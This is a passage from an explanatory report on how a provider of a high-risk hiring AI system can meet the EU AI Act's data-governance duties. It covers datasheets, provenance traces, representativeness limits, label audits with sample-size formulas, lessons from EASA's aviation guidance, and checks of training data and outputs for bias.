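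The state of the art changes, and this matters legally because Article 8(1) requires compliance in light of the "generally acknowledged state of the art". A limit that looks demanding this year may look lax in two years, but measures become outdated much more slowly. Counting the wrong dates in a random sample will be as sound a method in 2035 as it is now, so the company can keep the measure, put a date on the limit and review that limit on a schedule.

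Finally, people game targets. If developers know that applicants over 55 must make up 15% of the training data, they can copy the records of the older applicants they already have until the share is right, and the model learns nothing new about older people. Counting distinct applicants instead of records stops this trick, but there will be others. Keeping the target from the developers is hardly practical, since Article 9(8) requires metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but the company can keep the test sample from them. Under internal control, the same company employs the developers and the testers, so this protection depends on the company enforcing it.

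### Whether the law should contain the numbers

The best argument for the Act's open wording is that it lasts. The Act took more than three years to negotiate, and an accuracy figure in the 2021 proposal would have been based on the systems of 2021. As Schnitzer and colleagues point out, the open wording also follows the product safety template, which leaves technical details to standards. It also lets one law cover exam scoring and surgical robots, for which no common number would make sense.

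The argument against open wording such as "sufficiently" is that no one can tell in advance what complies. Market surveillance authorities may impose fines of up to €15 million for breaches of the high-risk requirements, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes. A provider that guesses too low risks the fine, while one that guesses too high spends more than its less careful competitors. Buscemi and colleagues warn that the same duty may lead to materially different checks in different organisations, sectors and member states. An applicant's protection would then depend on how the provider interprets "sufficiently".

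The case for open wording is a convincing reason to keep numbers out of the Act, but not out of every document. It rests on the unstated assumption that somebody will write the numbers into a lower-level document that is easier to revise. Where nobody has done so, the objection about uncertainty is stronger.

### A narrower task: finding a runway

Aviation has such a lower level, at least in draft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its machine learning guidance in March 2024 and proposed a third in June 2026 (EASA, 2026), so the details can change faster than a regulation can. The Act's requirements do not apply directly to aircraft, but EASA proposed detailed specifications in response to them in November 2025.

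By contrast, the US FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) focuses on planned modifications to medical devices, which it lets a manufacturer have reviewed in advance. EASA's guidance is closer to Article 10(3) because it deals with the completeness and representativeness of data.

One of its worked cases is a landing aid by the company Daedalean. A camera on the nose of a small aircraft films the view ahead, a neural network finds the runway in the image, and a display shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the correct approach path. The system is only for hard-surface runways, by day and in good visibility. This narrow scope is what makes completeness measurable. One of the methods EASA suggests works like this:

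1. The applicant lists the parameters that describe the operating conditions. For the landing aid these include altitude, angle of descent, sideways deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather, along with the brightness and contrast of the image.
2. It divides the range of each parameter into bands, as fine as that parameter requires.
3. The bands together form a grid, in which each cell is one combination of conditions.
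4. The applicant counts the images in each cell. An empty cell is a situation the data do not cover.

The number of cells in the grid grows quickly with the number of parameters. Eight parameters with four bands each (the bands are invented for this example) give 4⁸ = 65,536 cells, so a million images would average only about 15 per cell. The applicant can exclude impossible cells, such as a very high altitude right beside the runway.

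That supplies a property, a measure, a procedure and conditions, but the fifth part, the pass mark, is missing here too. EASA sets no minimum number of images per cell, and it leaves the applicant to define acceptable levels for measures of the model's robustness and stability. Unlike with the shortlisting system, an aviation applicant has to defend its choices to an authority before approval.

EASA treats representativeness separately from completeness, as a matter of whether the data occur in the right proportions. Standard statistical tests, such as the chi-square test, can compare the distribution of altitudes in the data with the expected one. A data set with equal numbers of images in every cell would be complete but probably unrepresentative, since pilots meet some conditions far more often than others. The AI Act uses the words "complete" and "representative" without defining them,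 so the software company could reasonably borrow EASA's distinction.

The landing project also guarded against gaming by having separate groups create the test data and the development data, and by keeping the test data inaccessible during development.

The aviation material still has gaps. EASA acknowledges that judging completeness takes "extensive expert work and expert judgement" in most cases, and that nobody can list every possible background in an image. The landing project did not set out its data quality requirements in full because that was beyond its scope. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) criticises EASA for not specifying the tools and processes for meeting its objectives. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, helps somewhat by proposing a selection grid of methods for checking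 data sets.

The software company can use the counting method with almost no changes. Its parameters might be occupation, language, country of qualification, years of experience and CV layout, and the empty cells would show which kinds of applicant are missing from its data. The labels are harder to check, because no instrument can independently measure whether someone would have been good at a job. In the landing project, by contrast, people mark the four corners of a runway in each image, and engineers can compare the system's output with satellite positioning or a radio landing system.

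## Documenting where the data came from and what was done to it

Anyone counting the wrong dates in the software company's training data first needs to know which files the company used, who supplied them and what its team has changed since. Much of this is impossible to reconstruct later. If an engineer fills 3,000 missing dates with estimates and leaves the company without recording which ones, the remaining staff can't tell the estimates from real dates. The AI Act therefore requires the provider to record this information before sale.

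### What the provider has to record

Article 10(2) lists what a provider's data governance must cover, and Annex IV sets the minimum contents of the technical file under Article 11, but the two lists do not quite match.

| Article 10(2) | Nearest item in Annex IV | Example from the shortlisting system |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Design choices | Key design choices, with reasons | Why the model learns from interview invitations and not from hires |
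| (b) Collection and origin; for personal data, the original purpose | Provenance, and how the provider obtained and selected the data; nothing on original purpose | Which employers supplied the applications, and that people sent them in to get a job |
| (c) Preparation, such as labelling and cleaning | Labelling procedures and cleaning methods | How the team removed duplicates |
| (d) Assumptions about what the data measure | Assumptions behind the design choices | That an invitation means the recruiter thought the applicant suitable |
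| (e) Availability, quantity and suitability | None | Whether 100,000 applications are enough for all the occupations on offer |
| (f), (g) Possible biases and measures against them | Metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts | Results by age group |
| (h) Gaps, and how to address them | None | Almost no applications for part-time jobs |

A company that followed only Annex IV would leave out the original purpose, the suitability assessment and the gaps, which the file needs because it has to demonstrate compliance with all of Article 10. Annex IV also requires less detail about validation and testing data (only their "main characteristics") than about training data, although Article 10(2) covers all three. The simplest solution is to keep the same record for each.

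The amended Article 11 lets small and medium-sized enterprises (fewer than 250 staff) and small mid-caps (fewer than 750) provide the Annex IV elements "in a simplified manner", if they also stay within certain financial limits. Companies that choose this option must use a form that the Commission is required to establish, and notified bodies must accept it. The 2026 amendments added small mid-caps because, according to the preamble, their administrative burdens are similar to those of smaller companies.

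As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have issued the form, and Article 11 sets no deadline for it. If the software company has 60 employees and hopes to use the form, it should plan on writing the full file for now. The form may not save much work on data, since Article 10 applies in full to companies of every size.

### The datasheet

Annex IV asks for a description of the training data "in terms of datasheets", but it neither defines the word nor prescribes a template. The term comes from electronics, where a component is sold with a sheet describing its characteristics and proper use. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Gebru and colleagues proposed that every data set should come with a similar document. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists some of its questions. They fall into seven groups:

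- motivation: who created the data set, on whose behalf and for what purpose;
- composition: what the records are, whether they contain errors or redundancies, and whether they identify people;
- collection: how the creators obtained the data;
- processing: how they cleaned and labelled them;
- uses: what the data set suits, and what nobody should use it for;
- distribution: how and when others can get it;
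- maintenance: who looks after it.

Later templates mostly change the intended reader or the format of the answers. Data cards are for the teams that work with a data set, and model cards describe a trained model instead of its data. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* adds a few questions on security. Audit templates turn the open questions into short fields that a checker can mark as present or absent. These fields make data sets easy to compare but provide little detail about any one of them.

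None of these templates was written for the AI Act, so the company should add to whichever one it picks. For example, the datasheet's question about motivation covers the purpose of the data set, while Article 10(2)(b) covers the original purpose of collecting the personal data, which is different for job applications. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests also adding the reasoning behind each treatment of missing values: why the team filled a gap with the most common value instead of deleting the record, and what the filled cell now means. It also recommends refusing to register any training data set without a datasheet, which the company can enforce by having its training program reject files that lack one.

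### A completed entry

The company's applications come from several employers, and each source needs its own entry because each has its own history. This example entry, for an insurance company, is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Content | 18,400 applications for 92 office vacancies, 2022 to 2024 |
| Origin | The insurer exported them from its recruitment software on 3 March 2026. The register holds the file's checksum. |
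| Original purpose | Filling those vacancies |
| Permission to reuse | Data agreement of 12 January 2026, with a legal opinion on file. Until June 2023 the insurer's privacy notice did not mention reuse, so we left out the 5,600 applications it received before then. |
| Label | "Invited to interview", from the insurer's status field. We compared 200 labels with interview calendars and found 6 wrong, all of them telephone interviews that nobody had logged. We then corrected the label for every telephone interview in the calendars. |
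| Cleaning | We removed 212 duplicates, keeping the latest version. We left 640 missing end dates blank, because an estimate could hide or invent a career break. |
| Records used | 12,588 |
| Assumption | An invitation means that the recruiter thought the applicant suitable. This is doubtful for the 9 vacancies with an internal favourite. |
| Suitability | Good for claims and accounting jobs. Too few applications for IT jobs to use alone. |
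| Known gaps | No part-time vacancies. Only 31 applicants have a diploma from outside the EU. We are looking for a second source for both. |
| Author and date | Head of data, 20 April 2026 |

An outsider can check this entry for errors. The counts have to add up (18,400 − 5,600 − 212 = 12,588), so if the training set holds 12,700 records from the insurer, something is wrong. By contrast, no evidence could contradict "data were cleaned using industry-standard methods", which would fill the same field.

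### Three tests of a datasheet

A datasheet with every field filled in can still be inaccurate, and even an accurate one can be useless to the person who needs it, so accuracy and usefulness need separate tests.

To check that the documentation is complete, the company fixes the list of fields in advance. Two people then mark each field as present, absent or not applicable, and settle their disagreements. The sensible pass mark is that no applicable field is absent, because an average would let twenty easy fields make up for a missing account of the labels. Each "not applicable" needs a reason, since otherwise it could be used to avoid awkward questions.

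**Are the entries true?** This takes a trace back to the source:

1. Draw 50 records at random from the data that actually went into training.
2. Find the original application for each, in the employer's system or the untouched export.
3. Find the agreement that allowed the company to use it. For a public data set, this would be the licence.
4. Find the evidence for the label, such as an entry in an interview calendar.
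5. Compare the original with the training record, and check that the datasheet accounts for every difference.

A record fails if any of these steps fails. Checking 50 records is a reasonable start but a weak guarantee. If all 50 pass, the company can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 5.8%, because 0.942⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05. In a set of 100,000, up to about 5,800 records could still be bad. To lower the limit to 1%, the company would need to check 299 records and find no failures.

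A random sample can also miss small sources. If one employer supplied 500 of the 100,000 applications, a random draw of 50 has a 78% chance of containing none of them, so the company should also draw a few records from every source. It should also trace in the other direction, taking 50 applications from the employers' files and checking that each is in the training data or that the datasheet explains its absence. Only this reverse trace would reveal, say, that a conversion program had silently dropped every scanned CV.

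The company should do the trace before release, because data protection law limits how long employers may keep old applications, and the originals may be gone within a year or two. The company must keep its technical file for ten years, so it should put the dated, signed result there.

To test whether a reader could act on the datasheet, the company gives it to an engineer from another team, who has to rebuild the training set from the raw files without asking the author anything. The number of records and the checksum should match those of the original. The engineer also uses the datasheet to answer a few questions whose answers were agreed beforehand, such as whether the company can use the insurer's data for part-time jobs, or which versions of the training set contain the application of someone who has asked for erasure. If the engineer has to contact the author, the datasheet has failed,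 even if everything in it is true.

### How good published documentation is

Audits of published data sets have mostly applied the first test and found the documentation poor. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) examined 100 popular data sets, 25 each from the public repositories Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and UC Irvine. It recorded whether each field was present on the page where users download the data. Very few data sets had more than half of the information.

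| Information | Share of data sets with it |
|---|---|
| Tasks that people have already used the data for | 95% |
| Number of records | 90% |
| Method of collection | 53% |
| Sampling, cleaning and labelling procedures | 39% |
| Period of collection | 19% |
| Uses to avoid | 2% |

The rows with the most missing information are mostly those relevant to Article 10(2). Only two of the 38 data sets about people came with information on whether those people had consented to the collection.

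The audit first appeared in 2023, so its data are older than the cited date suggests, and Hugging Face has grown nearly tenfold since. It also covered only the download page, and an accompanying research paper may well contain the missing information. Its finding about differences between repositories probably still holds, though. All the data sets on OpenML and UC Irvine had licence information, compared with 48% on Hugging Face, and Rondina and colleagues attribute such differences largely to whether the repository's form has a field for the information. This is a reason for companies to give each Article 10(2) item its own field in the form.

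Hutiri, Cimpoi and colleagues (2025), in *TEDI*, used a wider range of sources, including research papers, datasheets and project websites. They checked 114 data sets containing human voices against 143 yes-or-no indicators and found that only a few documented consent, privacy and harmful content. The gaps therefore exist not only because researchers checked the wrong sources. Documentation was more likely to mention these topics when the creators had collected the data directly from people or through crowdsourcing. The largest data sets tended to come from scraping, the automatic copying of material from the internet, and their documentation covered these topics less.

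Hutiri and colleagues also distinguish a bare "yes" from a "yes" with evidence. Documentation gets a bare "yes" if it states that participation was voluntary, and a "yes" with evidence if it includes a copy of the message that participants received. They stress that even a "yes" with evidence is an answer about the documentation, and that an auditor still has to judge whether people were really free to refuse.

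Neither audit checked whether the entries were true, so the real state of documentation could be worse than these figures indicate. The figures also don't show how well commercial providers will document their data. Most creators of these data sets were not writing for a regulator, whereas a company that could be fined has more reason to be thorough, but also to be vague about anything embarrassing.

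### When the training data belong to someone else

All of this assumes the company holds its training data. Suppose it instead licenses a large language model from another company and trains it further on its 100,000 applications. It can still document the applications, but it cannot see the text the supplier used to build the model, so it cannot complete even the first step of the trace for that text.

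The Act does not make clear whether Article 10 covers the supplier's text. It defines training data as data used to fit an AI system's "learnable parameters". Read literally, that includes the supplier's text, but the company cannot show that text it has never seen is relevant or sufficiently representative. A more practical reading would limit the duty to the data the company chose itself. Annex IV does at least require the company to describe any pre-trained system it used and how it modified that system.

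Article 25 is meant to help the company get some of what it lacks. Article 25(4) requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply fully. Since the 2026 amendments, the provision has explicitly mentioned AI models. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if the model is open-source.

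Article 25(2) covers a different case, in which a company turns a finished AI system that was not high-risk, such as a general office assistant, into one that screens job applicants. The original provider must then hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. It does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough, so the company should read them before building.

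Neither paragraph gives the company a right to the training data themselves. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, proposes what a supplier might disclose to support compliance with Article 10:

- the type and general content of the data;
- which quality checks and bias corrections it carried out;
- how it managed the data at each stage;
- where available, quality metrics, records of composition, known gaps and the results of bias assessments.

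This list of descriptions would make a decent contract annex, but the company could verify hardly any of them. Schnurr notes that the Act's preamble protects suppliers' trade secrets, and suggests that a supplier could show its most sensitive information, such as where it got its data, to a regulator or a trusted third party rather than to the company. Article 25(4) currently provides no separate legal basis for either kind of disclosure.

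Schnurr would also limit the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. If the software company rented the model through a cloud service, it would have to rely on whatever the cloud service had obtained from the model's maker. Schnurr is right that nobody can sign agreements with suppliers they cannot identify. But the limit would suit large suppliers, and the paper's series received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although they bear no responsibility for its conclusions. The Commission could settle the matter in the guidelines on responsibilities along the value chain that *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists.

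Even a forthcoming supplier that scraped billions of pages may not know who wrote them or on what terms. It may also be unable to rule out that the training data included information about the people in the company's test data. Many applicants publish their careers online, so the training data could include the job someone got in 2023, which the model would then appear to predict. The company can guard against this by testing on applications that arrived after the model's training ended, provided the supplier discloses that date.

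Schnurr notes that a provider can, in principle, test the finished system's performance without the supplier's help. Those test results are the company's best evidence, but they concern the system's accuracy under Article 15, whereas Article 10 covers the data. For the model's original data, the company can keep a datasheet that records, for every field, the supplier's answer or the word "unknown", with the date of the request and the reason for any refusal. An assessor could then check that the company asked and see which parts of the system rest on trust.

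Some biometric systems must be assessed by a notified body. If one fails because of its training data, Annex VII (in Osborne Clarke's consolidated text) requires it to be retrained before the provider can apply again. A provider that only rents the model cannot retrain it, and would have to persuade the supplier to do so or find another model.

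## Setting limits for representativeness, errors and gaps in data

The insurer's datasheet records that only 31 applicants had a diploma from outside the EU, but someone still has to decide whether 31 is enough. The same question arises for every quality named in Article 10(3), and Article 10(4) also requires the data to take account of the place and setting of use. A company that needs limits for these qualities would look first in the technical standards.

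### What the standards contain

The main international source is the ISO/IEC 5259 series on data quality for machine learning, whose Part 2 contains the measures. The final draft of that part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024), lists 23 data characteristics, including accuracy, completeness, relevance and representativeness. It lists balance separately from representativeness. Its scope covers a data quality model, the measures and guidance on reporting results, but does not mention acceptance limits.

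Part 3 sets requirements for managing data quality but "does not define a detailed process, methods or metrics", according to the catalogue entry for its European version (CEN/CENELEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2024). Part 4 covers general organisational approaches. Part 2 has been a European standard since May 2025, when ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) appeared, but that status alone gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

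The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing a separate standard for Article 10, prEN 18284, which was still a draft in July 2026 according to Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026). The project page of the German standards body, DIN's *Artificial Intelligence*, promises metrics and a methodology for "representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness", which closely follows Article 10(3). James Davenport leads the working group. Davenport (2025), in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, lists the main headings of the June 2025 version:

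- governance of data sets;
- methods for raw data;
- methods for annotations, which include labels;
- release of data sets;
- maintenance, including retirement;
- use in AI, especially the "semantic independence of testing data".

The last phrase presumably means that testing data should not contain reworded versions of the training data, such as the same CV rewritten for another vacancy. The group was not standardising the rules on using sensitive data to detect bias, partly because Davenport saw no obvious way to standardise a phrase such as "strictly necessary".

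None of this public material mentions limits. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) notes that ongoing projects are confidential, so an outsider can't tell whether the draft sets any. It would be unwise to plan as if it does.

The most detailed free source is *Data Solutions (DATA); Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (2026) from ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards body. It defines 18 metrics with formulas, and its developers built an open-source tool that scores any data set on them, according to Help Net Security's *18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*. But it is a technical report, not a standard, and it gives formulas for completeness, accuracy, coverage and label quality without setting passing scores.

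*Standardised bias?* argues that the Act leaves many difficult value questions about data to standards bodies. If those bodies supply only measures, the provider will have to answer those questions.

### Relevant

Relevance applies to both the columns and the rows of a data set. For the columns, an outside reviewer judges each input field's link to the work. A limit of 100% is realistic here because the company can delete any field that fails.

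Engineers may prefer to test a field by removing it, retraining the model and checking whether its predictions get worse. This measures whether the field helps prediction, but not whether it is relevant to the job. If employers seldom invited people from certain postcodes, removing the postcode would make the model worse at predicting invitations, even though where people live doesn't affect their ability to do the job. The test is therefore a good way to find fields the company can drop, but a poor justification for keeping the others.

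For the rows, the measure is the share of applications that fall within the intended purpose, by occupation, country and language. In the testing data, that share should be 100%. In the training data, up to 10% of applications might reasonably fall outside the intended purpose, since an application for a job the product doesn't serve may still help the model learn to read a CV.

This count doesn't measure how old the applications are. A 2015 application for an accounting job is within the intended purpose, but the job may have changed since. The company can check for this by training one model on the older half of its data and another on the newer half, then testing both on recent applications.

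### Representative of whom?

The usual measure of representativeness compares a group's share of the data with its share of a population. ISO/IEC defines the target population as the one "to which inferences are to be made". This leaves each project to choose its own, and that choice can determine whether the data counts as representative.

Suppose people over 55 make up 6% of the training data. The company requires each group's share of the data to be at least 80% of its share of the comparison population.

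| Comparison population | Share over 55 | Data share ÷ population share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past applicants to the employers that supplied the data | 6% | 100% | Pass |
| Present applicants for the vacancies the product serves | 15% | 40% | Fail |
| Everyone qualified for those vacancies | 22% | 27% | Fail |

Comparing the data with past applicants is nearly circular, because the data came from them. Article 10(3) refers to the people "in relation to whom" the system "is intended to be used", which suggests present applicants. The limit should therefore be based on a comparison with present applicants.

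The figure for everyone qualified is still useful. The gap between 15% and 22% means that many qualified older people don't apply, perhaps because of how employers word their advertisements. If an employer rewrites its advertisements, the mix of applicants will change and the data will no longer match it.

Before its first sale, the company has no current applicants to count. It can ask pilot customers for their applicant figures or, failing that, use labour-market statistics, and it should state the date of whichever it uses.

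A standard significance test, such as the chi-square test that aviation applicants can use, is a poor pass criterion here because its result depends on the size of the data set. If the expected share is 15%, a set of 100,000 records with a share of 14.7% fails at the usual 5% level, though the gap is trivial, while a set of 100 records with a share of 12% passes. Setting a limit on the gap between the expected and actual shares avoids this problem.

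Comparing one characteristic at a time also misses combinations. The data can have the right share of people over 55 and the right share of nurses but hardly any nurses over 55. Even a perfect match does not rule out bias, which needs separate checks.

### Enough cases in each group

Testing data that match population shares can still include too few people from a group to measure the system's error rate for that group reliably. Suppose the testing data are 2,000 applications drawn at random, of which 300 (15%) come from people over 55. If one in five of those 300 is qualified for the job, the company has only 60 cases for measuring how often the system wrongly rejects qualified applicants over 55.

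The margin of error at 95% confidence is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the measured rate and n the number of people tested. The layout test used 1.645 because it needed only an upper limit, whereas this margin extends in both directions. If the system wrongly rejects 20% of the qualified older applicants tested, the results are as follows.

| Qualified older applicants tested | Margin (percentage points) | Plausible range for the true rate |
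|---|---|---|
| 60 | ±10.1 | 10% to 30% |
| 100 | ±7.8 | 12% to 28% |
| 400 | ±3.9 | 16% to 24% |
| 1,537 | ±2.0 | 18% to 22% |

Halving the margin takes four times as many people. To find the number needed for a margin m, turn the formula round:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/m².

The company can use this to derive a limit. To know each group's rate to within 4 percentage points, it needs about 400 qualified people from each group in the testing data. If the rate p is not known in advance, the cautious choice is to assume 0.5, which raises the number to about 600.

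A random draw would need about 13,300 applications to include 400 qualified people over 55, because 400/(0.15 × 0.20) ≈ 13,333. Deliberately drawing extra older applicants requires far fewer applications, but the company must then correct the overall error rate. Suppose half the qualified people tested are over 55, and the system wrongly rejects 20% of them and 12% of the younger ones. The raw average is 16%. If only 15% of all qualified applicants are over 55, the correct overall rate is 0.15 × 20% + 0.85 × 12% = 13.2%.

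The formula also assumes that the cases are independent, but applicants for the same vacancy are not. If the system misreads one job description, it may wrongly reject everyone suitable for that job. Statisticians allow for this by dividing n by 1 + (k − 1)r, where k is the number of cases per vacancy and r measures how alike they are, from 0 to 1. With ten people from each of 40 vacancies and r at 0.05, the divisor is 1.45, so the 400 people count as about 276 independent ones and the margin grows from 3.9 to 4.7 points. The same number of people drawn from only ten vacancies would be weaker evidence.

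The points above concern testing data. For training data, no formula gives the number of older applicants a model needs to learn from, but the company can find out by experiment. It trains the model with records of 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 older applicants and measures the error rate for this group each time. If the last doubling still lowers the rate by several percentage points, the training data are probably insufficient. If the rate has levelled off, more records of the same kind won't help much, though better input fields might.

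Some groups will never reach the minimum of 400 qualified applicants. If the company can find only 40 with a diploma from outside the EU, the data fails the requirement for that group. The company can then look for more data or exclude such applications from the intended purpose. If it can do neither, it can warn employers in the instructions that it doesn't know how well the system works for this group and that a recruiter should read those applications in full.

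### Errors and label audits

ETSI's basic measure of errors is the share of checked labels that match a "gold standard" of expert-validated answers. In its example of labelled street scenes, 7 out of 10 labels are correct, or 70%. A box drawn round a pedestrian must overlap the expert's box by at least 90% to count as correct, but there is no limit on how many boxes may be wrong.

A label audit for the shortlisting system could work like this:

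1. Write down what counts as an error.
2. Fix the sample size, then draw that many records at random from the final data.
3. Have two people label each record without seeing the existing label or each other's answer.
4. Let a third person settle disagreements, using evidence such as interview calendars.
5. Count the errors and calculate the highest true rate that is still plausible.

The last step needs care when the audit finds no errors. The upper-limit formula from the layout test would give exactly 0%, which is absurd after a check of 300 records out of 100,000. With p as the highest plausible true rate, the calculation behind the 50-record trace gives a general rule:

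(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If an audit of 300 labels finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%, or roughly 1,000 wrong labels in the whole set. If the audit does find errors, auditors need a larger sample to support the same conclusion.

| Errors found | Sample needed to show, with 95% confidence, a true rate of at most 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

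The company has to pick a row before it starts sampling. If a team finds an error in its 299 records and keeps adding records until the result is acceptable, it gives itself several chances to pass. The company also needs a fresh sample after any large correction. In the insurer's data, 6 of 200 labels were wrong, so the true error rate could have been almost 6%. The insurer then corrected the telephone interviews, so those 200 labels no longer describe the data it trains on.

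Software can find errors faster by flagging labels that contradict a model's confident predictions. This is a good way to clean data, but the error rate among flagged labels is weak evidence of the rate among unflagged labels, so the audit still needs a random sample.

Published error rates give some idea of what is achievable. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used software to flag likely label errors in ten widely used test sets, then had people check them. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average, and about 6% in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. These are minimum figures because people checked only the flagged labels.

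For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck a sample of exam questions used to test language models. They estimated that 6.5% of the questions contained an error, but in virology the figure was 57% of those checked. An overall limit on errors would not have revealed this, so the company should audit each important group separately, with a full sample for each.

These figures show that label error rates of several per cent are common even in data that thousands of researchers have used, but not that such rates are acceptable in hiring. It is better to base the limit on how the company uses the labels. Suppose it wants to show that the system wrongly rejects at most 10% of qualified applicants. If 5% of the people labelled "qualified" are not, rejecting them would be correct but would count as a mistake, and these rejections could make up half of the 10%. A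 limit of 1% on label errors in the testing data would keep this effect small. The training data can contain more errors, but they must be random, since a model learns a consistent error as if it were a rule.

### When there is no correct label

An interview calendar can settle whether an employer invited someone, but nothing comparable can settle whether that person was suitable. Suppose two experienced recruiters each rate the same 100 applications, and each finds 20 suitable. They agree on 80 of the 100, which sounds good. But two people who picked 20 at random would agree on 68, since 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. A common correction for chance, Cohen's kappa, gives

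(0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38,

where perfect agreement would be 1.

That figure comes from 10 applicants whom both recruiters found suitable, 70 whom both rejected, and 20 on whom they disagreed. The sample therefore contains 10 qualified people if both recruiters must approve, or 30 if one approval is enough. Any measured rate of wrong rejections depends on which rule is used.

An error rate makes little sense for the 20 disputed applications. The company can first ask the recruiters why they disagreed. If one of them thought the job required a driving licence, clearer instructions will fix the problem, and the recruiters can rate the applications again. If they still disagree, the company should keep both ratings instead of forcing a majority, and report the system's results separately for agreed and disputed cases. It can set a minimum kappa for the rating procedure, but there is no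 natural cutoff for sufficient agreement.

### Missing values, groups and situations

A data set can be incomplete because it has blank fields, leaves out some kinds of people, or lacks circumstances that the system will encounter.

For **missing values**, ETSI calculates completeness by dividing the number of filled entries by the number required. In its example, five records from a pump have five required entries each. Three of the 25 entries are missing, so completeness is 88%, but only two of the five records have no gaps. A company that reports completeness should also report how many records have no gaps.

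The formula counts any filled cell as present, even if an engineer filled it with an estimate, so the company should measure completeness before filling any gaps. It also has to exclude legitimate blanks, such as the end date of a job that someone still holds.

A low overall rate of missing data can hide a much higher rate in one group. If 10% of applicants have had a career break, and end dates are missing for 11% of them and 1% of everyone else, the overall rate is only 2%. To set limits, the company can take complete applications, blank out one field at a time and count how many people lose their place on the shortlist. Fields whose absence removes many people from the shortlist need strict limits, and the rest can have looser ones.

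**Missing groups** are measured by coverage, the share of required categories that appear in the data. In ETSI's example, a sales data set with figures from eight of a country's ten regions has 80% coverage. A single record is enough for a category to count as present, so a data set with one nurse would cover nursing. Requiring a minimum number of cases per category solves this. Someone also has to list the required categories, and a missing group lowers the score only if it is on that list.

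**Missing situations** are the hardest to count. The data may contain no vacancy with 2,000 applicants or no diploma from a university that opened last year. The company can list such situations with recruiters' help and search the data for examples of each, but the list will never be complete.

The company can estimate how often a new application will have a combination of characteristics missing from its data. Suppose that 900 of the 100,000 applications each have a combination of occupation, country and CV layout that no other application shares. By a method that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed, the chance that the next application has a combination missing from the data is about 900/100,000, or 0.9%. The company could set a limit of 1% on this figure. The estimate assumes that future applications resemble past ones, so it doesn't account for a new market, and it covers only the characteristics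 the company chose to combine.

### The place and setting of use

Article 10(4) requires data sets to take account of the "geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting" in which the provider intends the system to be used, as far as its purpose requires. For the shortlisting system, these words could mean:

- geographical: which diplomas and job titles exist in each country;
- contextual: whether the occupation has a shortage of applicants or a surplus;
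- behavioural: how people present themselves, including those who now draft applications with a chatbot;
- functional: whether an employer uses the scores to pick 20 people from 200, or to discard the bottom ten.

A practical test is to train the model without one employer's data, test it on that employer's applications, and repeat this for every other employer. Suppose the system wrongly rejects 15% of qualified applicants at employers included in the training data, but 24% at employers left out. A new customer should then expect a rate close to 24%, and the system would fail a limit of 5 percentage points on the difference. The same test works for countries, but it can't reveal much about small firms if every employer that supplied data is large.

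The company can also compare its data with a sample from the new customer by training a simple model to distinguish the two. If the model, given equal numbers of records from each, does no better than the 50% expected from guessing, the data sets are similar in the respects it can detect. A high score is harder to interpret because the difference may come only from the customer's application form, so the score can justify a closer look but shouldn't be used as a pass/fail limit.

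Under Article 42(1) of the Act, a system is presumed to comply with Article 10(4) if its training and testing data reflect the specific setting of its intended use, even without a harmonised standard. The company still has to show that the data reflect that setting, and results from the employers it left out would be better evidence than a description of where the data came from.

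## Checking data and outputs for bias

Data that match the pool of applicants can still reflect the employers' prejudices, so Article 10(2) of the AI Act has two separate points on bias. Point (f) requires the provider to examine its data sets for biases likely to affect people's health and safety, harm their fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Point (g) requires "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" those biases.

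Neither point specifies how to measure bias or how much is allowed. In *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act*, Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues (2025) criticise this gap and warn that, without clear guidance, AI systems may perpetuate existing biases.

Both points mention only data sets, but Chhun, Fliche and Uri (2026), in *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector*, a discussion paper by staff of the French banking and insurance supervisor, argue that the duty must extend to a system's outputs, because it concerns the effects of using the system. They describe a check that compares gaps between groups in the training data with gaps in the outputs. Suppose that, in the training data, employers invited 12% of younger applicants and 9% of those over 55. If the shortlisting system also selects 12% and 9%, it has passed on the employers' gap, which points to the data as the cause. If it selects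 12% and 6%, it has widened the gap, and the company should look for the cause in the training of the model.

Point (f) gives special weight to cases where "data outputs influence inputs for future operations", and the shortlisting system is one of them. Recruiters rarely invite people the system has left out, so if the company retrains the model on recent invitations, the model learns from its own earlier choices. One safeguard is to have recruiters read every application for some vacancies without seeing the scores, and to compare their invitations with those for other vacancies.

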